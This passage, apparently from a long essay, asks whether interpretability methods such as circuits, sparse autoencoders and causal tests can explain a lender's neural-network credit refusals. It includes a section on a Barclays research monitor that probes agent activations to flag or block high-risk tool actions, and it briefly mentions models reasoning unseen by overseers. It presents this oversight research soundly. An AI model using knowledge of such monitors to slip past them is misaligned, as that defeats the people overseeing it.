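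Some of the failures occur because the method takes the model's attention as given, so a graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(B)", but omits how the model identified 1945, the date in option B, as correct. A graph of the lender's network would likewise omit why an attention head matched a wage payment with particular bills, which is the step an applicant with unusual wages would most want to question.

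In another case, the model refused a request written in scrambled spelling for malware, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace where the refusal came from. Unusual inputs cause this problem more often, and unusual applicants are presumably the most likely to dispute a decision.

Outsiders can now use the method. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *Circuit-Tracer*, a software library for finding circuits made of features, with an interface for people who do not program. An auditor with access to a model's weights would not have to rely on graphs the developer selected.

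The main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be to understand networks fully by decomposing them into components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards work that should help with safety within 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. He attributes the shift partly to urgent needs, since newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A lender should not expect Anthropic to deliver full decomposition soon, although the shift doesn't show that it is impossible.

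In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues list the search for complete mechanistic understanding as one of six research directions. They write that it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

### Circuits with proofs

An analyst normally checks a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how to prove that a circuit agrees with its network on every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tried. They require

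‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z within a small distance of the chosen examples. Here f_G(z) is the network's output, f_C(z) is the circuit's output with all other components held fixed, and δ is the largest difference they accept. They join the circuit and the network at the input and use a program called a verifier to check whether any z in the region breaks the rule. If the verifier proves that none does, the circuit passes.

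They compared this with ordinary sampling on small networks that process images:

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Average time, sampling | Average time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
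| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

All the circuits found by proof held across the region, while most of those found by sampling were unreliable for inputs very close to the ones used to find them. The circuits found by proof were only slightly larger, averaging about 19 parts instead of 16 for the photographs. If a lender used a sampled circuit to explain why it refused an applicant, the explanation might no longer be accurate if one of her payments had been a few euros higher.

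Hadad and colleagues also show that a common way of removing unnecessary parts, which is to try deleting them one at a time, can fail. Their example is a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and always outputs x₂. One component supplies x₂, and two others each supply x₁ but cancel each other out. An analyst who tests the three components one at a time will conclude that all of them are necessary, because removing only one of the x₁ components spoils the cancellation, even though removing both leaves the output correct.

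If x₁ were the applicant's sex, the lender's account would list two components that use it, although sex has no effect on the decision. Hadad and colleagues prove that a simple deletion procedure avoids this mistake if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and describe conditions that guarantee this.

The proofs show only that the circuit and the network produce similar outputs. They do not establish that a component measures irregular wages, let alone that its use is fair. They also depend on verifiers that cannot yet handle the largest models, and none of the four experiments involved a transformer like the lender's. Still, a second expert can check a proof without sharing the first expert's judgement, and courts may come to value that.

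### Monitoring AI agents at Barclays

Banks have found a use for interpretability that requires much less than a complete account of the model. Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater of Barclays tested a monitor for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps and can use outside tools. An agent might look up a price, place a trade or send an instruction to a client. Ordinary logs show a mistaken trade only after the agent has made it, so the monitor reads the model's activations just before each step.

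The monitor first uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained for this purpose, to convert the activations into a short list of active features. Two simple classifiers, called probes, then take this list as input. One estimates whether the next step needs a tool, and the other rates the risk of the next tool action as low, medium or high. The bank could then let the action proceed, send it to a person for review, or block it.

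Tatsat and Shater tried this on two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, with roughly 20 and 27 billion parameters. Both are far larger than GPT-2 Small or the image networks in the work on proofs, but the task is also much easier because the monitor only has to detect a warning sign and can ignore everything else in the model.

A probe that uses raw activations predicts better than one that uses features, but Tatsat and Shater prefer features because an auditor can see which ones set off an alarm. Their probe adds up the features with fixed weights, so each alarm comes with a breakdown much like that of a credit scorecard. The breakdown is only as reliable as the features' labels, which a language model wrote from examples of text that strongly activated each feature. Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk ratings used in training by keyword, and the high-risk actions included logging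 in and sending messages to outsiders.

Tatsat and Shater also ablated the most important features, setting them to zero and running the probe again. If the alarm stops, it depended on those features. The experiment does not show that the features caused the agent to act, a question the paper leaves to future work. A bank could therefore explain why it blocked a payment ("the monitor detected signs of a high-risk action") without knowing why the agent was about to make it.

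Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) discussed the project's method with Shater and Tatsat in an October podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*. The same month, Mannix (2026) described it as a research setup in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, so it was apparently not yet used on real transactions. An earlier study by Tatsat and Shater was closer to the lender's problem because it applied interpretability to credit risk analysis and bias detection. But it also studied language models, and a bank that scores applicants from their transactions would first have to find and label the features of its own network.

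## Parts with several functions and functions spread over many parts

The labels in a circuit diagram, such as "name mover" or "measures irregular wages", suggest that each part has one job and each job belongs to one part. The argument's second premise depends on this. But a part may have a second job, like the wage neurons that also respond to money sent abroad, and several parts may do the same job. If two groups of neurons measure irregular wages, switching off one of them may wrongly suggest that wages did not matter.

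### Three facts in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory.

Suppose one layer of the lender's network has two neurons but has to pass on three facts about an applicant: whether her income is unusually low (i), whether her employment has been unusually short (e), and whether she lives in one particular postcode (p). Each fact is 1 if true and 0 if not. Draw the activations as a point on a sheet of paper, with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical. Each fact moves the point one unit in its own direction. Only two directions can be at right angles on a flat sheet, so the network spreads the three evenly, 120 degrees apart. With income along the horizontal axis, this gives

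neuron 1 = i − 0.5e − 0.5p

neuron 2 = 0.87e − 0.87p

Neither neuron responds to income alone. Neuron 1 responds to all three facts. Neuron 2 does not respond to income, but its activation rises with short employment and falls with the postcode.

A later layer can still recover each fact by measuring how far the point lies in that fact's direction and treating negative results as zero:

| True of the applicant | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Income readout | Employment readout | Postcode readout |
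|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short employment only | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Postcode only | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Low income and postcode | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readouts are perfect when only one fact is true. When two are true, they interfere with each other, and when all three are true, they cancel out, so the applicant looks the same as someone with an ordinary income, a long-held job and a different address. These mistakes matter little if the facts rarely coincide, so superposition suits features that are usually zero.

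Recovering the features depends on treating negative results as zero. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with this step recovers both almost perfectly, but a purely linear one always leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained. This is a problem for a bank that puts a simple, readable linear model on top of a network's output, as Revolut can. If the output holds features in superposition, the linear model picks up the interference between them.

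Suppose the lender tells a regulator that neuron 1 measures low income. For the applicant in the fourth row, living in the postcode has halved the activation. Her address has unintentionally changed a number that the lender describes as income. The result resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck, except that the network never had a separate place for income.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Two neurons can represent two facts along perpendicular directions, each turned 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both facts, but anyone who knows the angle can separate them exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether directions overlap, not by how single neurons respond. The lender can fix its account of the rotated case by choosing better parts, but in superposition the facts still interfere when both are present, whichever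 parts it chooses.

### Looking for features with one meaning

Researchers try to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders, the tool that Tatsat and Shater used in their monitor for AI agents. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input. Given the activations h of a layer, it computes

z = ReLU(Wh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, z is a list of feature activations and ĥ is the reconstruction. W, b, D and c are numbers set in training, which minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features at once:

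‖h − ĥ‖² + α · penalty(z)

The list z is longer than h, but most of its entries are zero for any given input. For the two-neuron layer, z would have three entries. If training worked, the three columns of D would point 120 degrees apart and each entry would stand for one fact. The autoencoder would not label the entries as income, employment and postcode, so someone would have to work out those labels from examples.

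The true features of a real network are unknown, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four popular sparse autoencoder designs on artificial activations, made from 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When every feature was equally common, one design recovered nearly all of them, while another recovered 3. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the best design recovered 43% and the other three only 7–9%. All four still captured about 71% of the variance in the activations, even though they found almost exclusively the most common features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used a larger artificial test with correlated and nested features, and also found that sparse autoencoders could reconstruct activations well without learning good features.

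Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models, with some parts held at or near random values. These did about as well as normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on how closely written labels matched the features, 0.69 against 0.72 on finding known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits to the model's knowledge. The normal autoencoders may still have found something real. But a lender that reported a label score of 0.90 to a regulator would show very little unless it also reported a partly random autoencoder's score on the same network.

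Even a real feature may not be a stable unit. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as a larger autoencoder replacing one broad feature with several specific ones. Suppose that irregular wages add 4 points to an applicant's risk score and her debts add 2.5. A small autoencoder has one feature for irregular wages. A larger one has five, such as late wages and seasonal wages, each active on a few of her wage payments and each adding 0.8. A lender that reports the largest contribution would name her wages if it used the small autoencoder and her debts if it used the larger one, although the network is the same.

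Feature absorption is harder to notice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature for words starting with L that may stay off for "lion" because a separate "lion" feature is already on and the training penalty discourages using both. Similarly, a feature for irregular wages might stay off for fruit pickers if the autoencoder has a separate feature for harvest pay. An auditor who switched off the irregular wages feature and saw no change in the fruit pickers' scores would wrongly conclude that the timing of their wages had not counted against them.

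Researchers usually measure both problems using the first letters of words, as in *Tree SAE* (2026), because anyone can check whether a word starts with L. The lender could build a similar test from the dates of wage payments. Better training also helps. The method in *C²R* (2026) produced less absorption than competing methods in five training runs on a model with about 2 billion parameters, and again on one with 8 billion.

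### Different features from the same network

Paulo and Belrose tested how much an autoencoder's features depend on the random numbers it starts training from. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only those numbers. They counted a feature as shared if two separate measures gave it the same close counterpart in the other autoencoder. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. For a much smaller model, 42% were shared, and across nine runs about 35% of features appeared in only one. Many of the unmatched features had good descriptions, so each run missed features that another run found. An older autoencoder design gave more consistent results.

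More data helps, but the usual quality checks do not show how much is enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full-data version, but for one design only 2% of the features strictly matched the full version's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

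The best reply comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Deleting four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and built an autoencoder mostly from the stable ones, with no apparent loss in reconstruction quality.

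A lender could follow this method and report only stable features. That would be a reasonable way to describe how its network treats applicants in general, but a less satisfactory way to explain its decision to the woman who was refused. Unstable features are active less than half as often as stable ones, so a low average effect may hide a large effect on the few applicants for whom they are active.

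Autoencoders also leave part of the activations unexplained, which researchers call dark matter. The error nodes in Anthropic's attribution graphs come from a similar shortfall. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose autoencoders with ones trained on clinical text. The specialised ones left less unexplained, but more of what remained was nonlinear, meaning that a better autoencoder could not learn it as directions. The lender should therefore train on its own customers' transactions, but still expect some of the activations to remain unexplained.

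### Backup and counterweights

When researchers remove part of a language model, the rest often makes up for some of the loss. The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small were an early example. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They gave Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers then contributed to the answer.

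After an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the model, where these effects were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that had added 10 points to the right answer would have lowered that answer's score by only about 3. Wang and colleagues had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches parts off, but Chinchilla was trained without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behaviour for single attention heads in models of various sizes and families, though the repair was imperfect.

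Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation, in which no part takes over from another. (Seth and Sankarapu also co-wrote *Interpretability as Alignment*.) Instead of only removing a signal, they turned it down gradually, from its normal level (λ = 1) through zero (λ = 0) to its opposite (λ = −1). They found that the contribution of a typical later component follows a straight line:

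E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which always opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength. Suppose a signal adds 4 points and a counterweight has own = 0 and γ = −2. Normally, the counterweight subtracts 2 points, leaving a total of 2. If an analyst removes the signal, the counterweight contributes 0 and the total is 0. Removing the 4-point signal lowers the score by only 2 because the counterweight, still following the same rule, no longer subtracts 2 points. This looks as if something repaired half the damage.

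In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 later components that the signal could reach followed such a line, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for names, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach did too, and all seven were counterweights. The evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, so counterweights may not explain every case of backup. If the lender's network works this way, calling a component "a backup for the wage neurons" would get its role backwards, because in the applicant's actual case the component was lowering her estimated risk.

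Some functions are concentrated in a few neurons. In each of the four models, Ahmad and colleagues traced more than half of the total effect on the true-or-false answer to one or two neurons. Some circuits also appear to lack a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits that language models use to distinguish living from non-living things. After removing the main circuit from each of four models, the researchers searched again with the same method and found no compact replacement, though they could not rule out a more diffuse one.

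The hardest case to analyze is one in which two parts are active together and either would be enough to produce the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares it to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would break it. Mueller pointed out that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model, where the effects of similar components usually add up, so that removing any one makes a visible difference. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, reported connections in GPT-2 Small that come close to this case, since removing one barely changes the output because another performs the same function.

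Chen and colleagues detect these connections by combining two experiments. The first corrupts one connection in a normal run, which has little effect because the other connection still works. The second restores one connection in a corrupted run, where the effect is clear because one working connection is enough. Most methods for finding circuits use only the first experiment, so an auditor who relies on them could miss both connections.

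### Which head caused the refusal?

Suppose the lender's network refuses anyone with a risk score above 2. For one applicant, attention heads A and B each add 3, and nothing else affects her score:

| Heads left on | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | Refused |
| A only | 3 | Refused |
| B only | 3 | Refused |
| Neither | 0 | Approved |

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which something is a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The applicant would still have been refused if either head A or head B alone had been missing, so neither head counts as a cause of the refusal, although together they produced the whole score.

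Legal scholars have a different test for such cases. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) traces it to Hart and Honoré and, in a more detailed form, to Wright. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS) of conditions that actually occurred. Head A forms a sufficient set by itself, because 3 is above 2. Without A, nothing in that set would produce a refusal, so A was a cause. The same reasoning makes B a cause too.

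The same paper criticizes the NESS test for not defining "sufficient". An analyst can calculate whether a set of heads in a neural network is sufficient, but must first choose what the other heads output. The table sets these outputs to zero. If the analyst instead used each missing head's average output for refused applicants, say 1.5, the score would be 3 with both heads missing. The applicant would still be refused, so neither head would count as a cause.

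*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses a formal definition of causation that keeps some conditions as they actually were and looks for a minimal set of changes that would have prevented the outcome. Under this definition, the two heads together are the cause, and neither head alone is. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, notes that the idea behind the NESS test is widely shared but that there is no consensus among the dozens of competing definitions. Beckers derives twelve more definitions and recommends one of them.

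McGrath and colleagues asked a similar question about the Hydra effect: whether the responsible component is the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the circuits that compensate when that layer is removed. For a lender in the EU, the layer seems the better answer, because the CJEU asked for the procedure and principles "actually applied". A component that would have led to the same refusal in other circumstances was not applied to this applicant.

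The choice of test matters more if the two heads respond to different facts. Suppose A responds to the applicant's postcode and B to her irregular wages. The lender could truthfully tell her that it would have refused her wherever she lived. A court that applied only the but-for test might then dismiss her complaint that the lender penalised her for her address, although the address alone added enough points for a refusal. Under the NESS test, her address was a cause of the refusal. An American adverse action notice would probably have to mention both facts, because they contributed equally and the lender must not leave out a principal reason.

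A component that helps the applicant can also change which other components count as but-for causes of a refusal. Suppose a third head, C, takes off 2 points because she has savings. Her score is now 4, and without A it would be 1, which is too low for a refusal. A is therefore now a but-for cause of the refusal, and so is B, although neither head has changed.

The NESS test finds too many causes when a function is spread over many components. If 100 heads each add 0.03, the score is 3. Any 67 of them add up to 2.01, which is enough for a refusal, but any 66 add up to 1.98, which is not. Every head is therefore a necessary element of some sufficient set. A lender that had to justify each cause would have to justify all 100 heads under the NESS test and none under the but-for test.

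### Dividing the refusal between the heads

If A and B were both causes, the lender might want to report how much each contributed. A common method is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains of a joint effort. Here it would work like B-Shap, the US bank's method for choosing the reasons in its notices, but it would measure the contributions of components instead of input factors.

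For a component k, the Shapley value is the average over all orders of

v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S),

where S is the set of components already added, and v is 1 if a set produces a refusal and 0 if it does not. With two heads there are two orders. If A comes first, it changes the decision and B adds nothing. If B comes first, the reverse happens. Each head gets half.

Now suppose an analyst with a finer tool divides B into two components that each add 1.5. There are six orders. A changes the decision if it comes first or second, because half of B is not enough for a refusal. It makes no difference only if it comes last. A's share is therefore 4/6, and each half of B gets 1/6. If A responds to the postcode, the postcode's share of the refusal has risen from a half to two thirds, only because the analyst described the wages in more detail. The lender could reduce the postcode's share to a third by dividing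 A instead:

| What the analyst divides | Head A (postcode) | Head B (wages) |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal, with two heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The refusal, with B in two halves | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| The refusal, with A in two halves | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The score of 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Dividing the score avoids this problem here because the contributions add up. A part's share of the score can still differ from its share of the refusal. If A added 5 points and B added 3, their shares of the score would be 62.5% and 37.5%, but they would share the refusal equally, since either alone would have been enough.

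Shapley proved that his method is the only one that meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that interchangeable components receive equal shares. These conditions are sensible for a fair division, but they do not determine whether to divide the score or the decision, where one component ends and the next begins, or what it means for a component to be absent. A regulator could fix these choices in advance, much as accounting rules fix how quickly a company writes off a machine, and lenders' figures would then be comparable. But a lender that told an applicant "your address caused half of this refusal" would be presenting as a measurement a figure that depends on the regulator's choices.

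### Directions and groups as parts

Supporters of decomposition can reply that nobody has to use neurons or heads as the parts. In the two-neuron layer, the analyst can describe the three directions instead. The readout for short employment, for example, is

ReLU(−0.5 × neuron 1 + 0.87 × neuron 2),

and it is about employment even though neither neuron is. In the example of the refusal, the analyst can treat A and B as a single part that adds 6 points. Removing that part reverses the decision, so it passes the but-for test.

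Williams and colleagues defend this flexibility. They note that researchers increasingly look for more abstract or distributed parts, and argue that feature splitting looks like a failure only to someone who expects a single correct decomposition. Consistent with this, Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features found by an autoencoder are a useful way to divide the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

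If this reply is right, the second premise may well be true of networks, since some choice of directions and groups might give each part a single function, at least approximately. But the lender also has to show the result to someone, which becomes harder with parts chosen this way.

A direction in a real layer is a weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of neurons. It is not part of the engineers' design, so an auditor examining it has to start with the autoencoder that found it and the label someone gave it. There are also many directions to examine. The autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B had 131,072 features each. A reviewer who spent one minute on each feature would need about 270 eight-hour days for that layer alone. Weight-sparse training might give neurons fewer functions, but it requires training a new, more expensive network.

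Groups are hard to find because there are so many possible combinations. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller considers it infeasible to test every combination and suggests searching step by step, which could still miss two heads that make a difference only together. Mueller also recommends injecting activity into inactive components, as well as removing it from active ones, because this may reveal either of two redundant components.

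Larger groups are often more reliable but less informative to an outsider. Gerasimov and colleagues found that although unstable features differ from run to run, together they span much the same region of the activation space each time. A lender could cite that region with some confidence that another analyst would find it too. But the region has about 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole space, and nobody could sum up its function in a sentence. An outsider would learn little from being told that the largest possible group, the entire network, estimates the chance of default.

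Grouping can also combine an acceptable function with an unacceptable one. If A responds to the postcode and B to irregular wages, the pair raises the score of people who live in certain postcodes or are paid irregularly. The lender's defence for using irregular wages does not justify using the postcode. To justify what each head does, the lender would have to separate them again, and it could then truthfully say of each one that it made no difference to the refusal.

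## Whether two analysts would give the same account

If the refused applicant sues, she and the lender may each hire an expert to examine the network. The argument's third premise requires the two experts' accounts to be faithful and to agree, and agreement is harder to achieve. Researchers have found pairs of circuits in the same network that pass the usual tests of faithfulness equally well but have almost nothing in common.

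### Two accounts of four neurons

Imagine that the lender also has a tiny network that flags inconsistent applications. Its first input, e, is 1 if the applicant's form mentions a job. Its second, w, is 1 if wages arrive in her account. Four neurons each compute one number:

A = ReLU(e + w)

B = ReLU(e + w − 1)

C = ReLU(e − w)

D = ReLU(w − e)

The network flags the application if A − 2B + C + D is above 0.5.

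| Applicant | A | B | C | D | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No job on the form, no wages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Job on the form, no wages | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Wages, no job on the form | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Job on the form, wages | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

One analyst sets C and D to zero and finds that the network makes the same decision in all four cases. She reports that A counts the signs of employment and B cancels the count when there are two. Another analyst sets A and B to zero and also finds the decisions unchanged. He reports that C detects people who claim a job but receive no wages, and D detects people with undeclared wages. Neither analyst has made a mistake. Of the 16 possible selections of neurons, six reproduce every decision, and the two smallest share no neurons.

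An applicant who listed a job but shows no wages might care whether she gets the first account, in which the network detected only one sign that she works, or the second, in which it has a neuron for people who may be lying about their jobs.

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the evidence fits several values of it equally well. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that explanations of small networks can be non-identifiable, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Méloux's team trained small networks on logical functions and listed every valid explanation, using both of the usual strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same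 network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

A proof like those of Hadad and colleagues would not distinguish between the two circuits in the example, because both give the same output as the network on every possible input.

Some differences between accounts are harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, so a circuit must have more than one. For example, "The network flags mismatches" and "C detects people who claim a job but receive no wages" can both be true. But the level of detail doesn't explain why the two analysts disagree, since they chose the same level and still named different neurons.

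Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. Both claims could be true of the four neurons, but two different explanations can pass the same well-defined test. In the full account, each pair of neurons adds 1 of the 2 points that get an applicant flagged, so an analyst who stops at the first small circuit that passes will miss half of the explanation.

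### Circuits that barely overlap

Real language models have the same problem. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 Small for a circuit that completes a sentence with the right name, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second 1,289. Both produced the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 (4.1%) of the 2,351 connections that appeared in either.

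The circuits also differed when the team ran the search 20 times without the penalty, changing only the random starting numbers. Of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in all 20. The team also tried ACDC, a widely used method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. They varied only the arbitrary order in which ACDC visited the attention heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 were common to all of them.

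The smallest circuit found has three connections and a single attention head, 10.7, and it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as working against the right answer. The two findings may well be compatible. In the three-connection circuit, the head gets no information about where to look, so it probably lowers the score of every name in the sentence, and lowers the wrong name, "John", more because it occurs twice. Still, one expert could tell a court that head 10.7 produces the right answer and another that it works against it, and each could cite an experiment.

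A lender could misuse the penalty. If one attention head responded to postcodes, the lender could penalise that head and keep searching until it found a faithful circuit without it. The resulting account would pass the usual test but leave out the part an applicant most needs to know about. Chen, Jin and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that circuits remain meaningful and causally relevant, but that researchers should stop presenting any one of them as *the* mechanism behind a task.

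Disagreement may be most likely in close cases. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". Copying the activity of 12 selected neurons from a simpler question about the film's main character changed the answer to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that four neurons were enough in one model.

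Across three small language models, the full group of 12 neurons changed the preferred answer to 28 questions. For 17 of those questions, either of two subsets with no neuron in common could change the answer alone. These included 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident, but only 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results and calls the pattern exploratory. If the pattern holds for credit decisions, experts will disagree most about applicants near the lender's limit, who probably also have the most reason to dispute a refusal.

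### 15,840 ways to analyse one model

In August 2026, a researcher measured how much such choices would affect a filing under the AI Act, again using GPT-2 Small and the name task. The researcher listed seven choices an analyst has to make, including which measure to use for evaluating circuits. Every option came from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could defend it. Combining the options gave 15,840 settings. A fixed program then translated each circuit into a short statement modelled on Annex IV, the AI Act's list of what belongs in the technical file.

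Of the 15,840 settings, 7,561 yielded a statement. Pairs of these statements disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement came from 41.1% of the analyses. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

The flip rate is the share of analyst pairs that disagree. Suppose ten analysts examine the lender's network. Five say it relies mainly on irregular wages, three say it relies on debts, and two say it relies on the spacing of card payments. Ten analysts form 45 pairs. The five who named wages form 10 agreeing pairs, the three who named debts form 3, and the two who named payment spacing form 1. The other 31 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%. The top share, which is the share of analysts who gave the most common answer, is 50%.

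The researcher proposes a filing threshold based on the top share. A provider could file a statement only if

top share ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the share of dissenting analyses that the regulator will tolerate. If α is 10%, at least nine of the ten analysts must agree, so the statement about wages fails. The most common statement about GPT-2 Small would pass only if the regulator tolerated 58.9% dissent.

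The headline figure overstates the disagreement in one respect, because each statement included the circuit's size, which depended heavily on the settings. When the researcher dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1% on average. It was 45% among circuits with 10 connections and zero among those with 5,000 or more. The agreement among the large circuits may not mean much, because a circuit that includes so much of the network will look widely distributed whichever connections it contains. At equal size, the circuits did give more stable statements than random circuits on average, so the analysis detected something real.

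Standardising a single choice helped less. Fixing the evaluation measure, the most influential of the seven, left a flip rate of 59.4%.

The experiment covers one small model and one task, and a rule the researcher had fixed in advance excluded 52% of the settings. The rest were unevenly spread across the evaluation measures. The researcher has registered a plan to repeat the experiment on another model, Pythia-160m, with 924 settings, but had not done so when the results appeared.

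The statements in the experiment, such as "early layers, distributed", describe where in the network a computation takes place. None of the duties in the AI Act, the GDPR or Regulation B requires this kind of description. An authority is much more likely to ask whether the network uses an applicant's postcode, and two analysts who disagree about layers might agree about postcodes. The experiment could not test this, because nobody disputes what information GPT-2 Small needs to complete a sentence with "Mary". Its results are therefore stronger evidence against per-component justification, which depends on saying which part did what, than against using interpretability research in regulation at all.

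### Different circuits, same computation

Makou and colleagues give a reason to expect analysts to agree about what a network does, even when they disagree about its parts. In their copying task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. They varied only how common the words were, using four bands from rarer to very common and a mixed control group. They ran ACDC three times for each group in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

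The circuits differed a lot. In the largest model, two circuits found with words from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their connections on average, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. The gap is small but statistically reliable, and an analyst could have taken it as evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

To test that idea, the team ran each circuit on words from the other bands. In a mid-sized model, circuits found with rarer words were right 96.5% of the time on more common words, and circuits found with more common words were right 91.7% of the time on rarer ones. (In the largest model, the second figure fell to 71.7%, which the team attributes to the smaller size of the circuits for common words.) The team also took the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits and added them to the connections common to all bands.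 The added connections helped with other bands 81–97% as much as with their own. The team calls the apparent difference between bands "phantom specialization".

To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the team also trained small models to follow two different rules, one for each of two cues. In six of these models, other experiments had confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still miss very small effects, and the team did not look for specialisation among features inside a component.

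If this result applies more widely, the two experts in the applicant's case could name different connections and both be right that her irregular wages raised the estimate. Similarly, the two analysts of the four-neuron network disagree about the neurons, but both would say that the network flags applications where the form and the bank account do not match.

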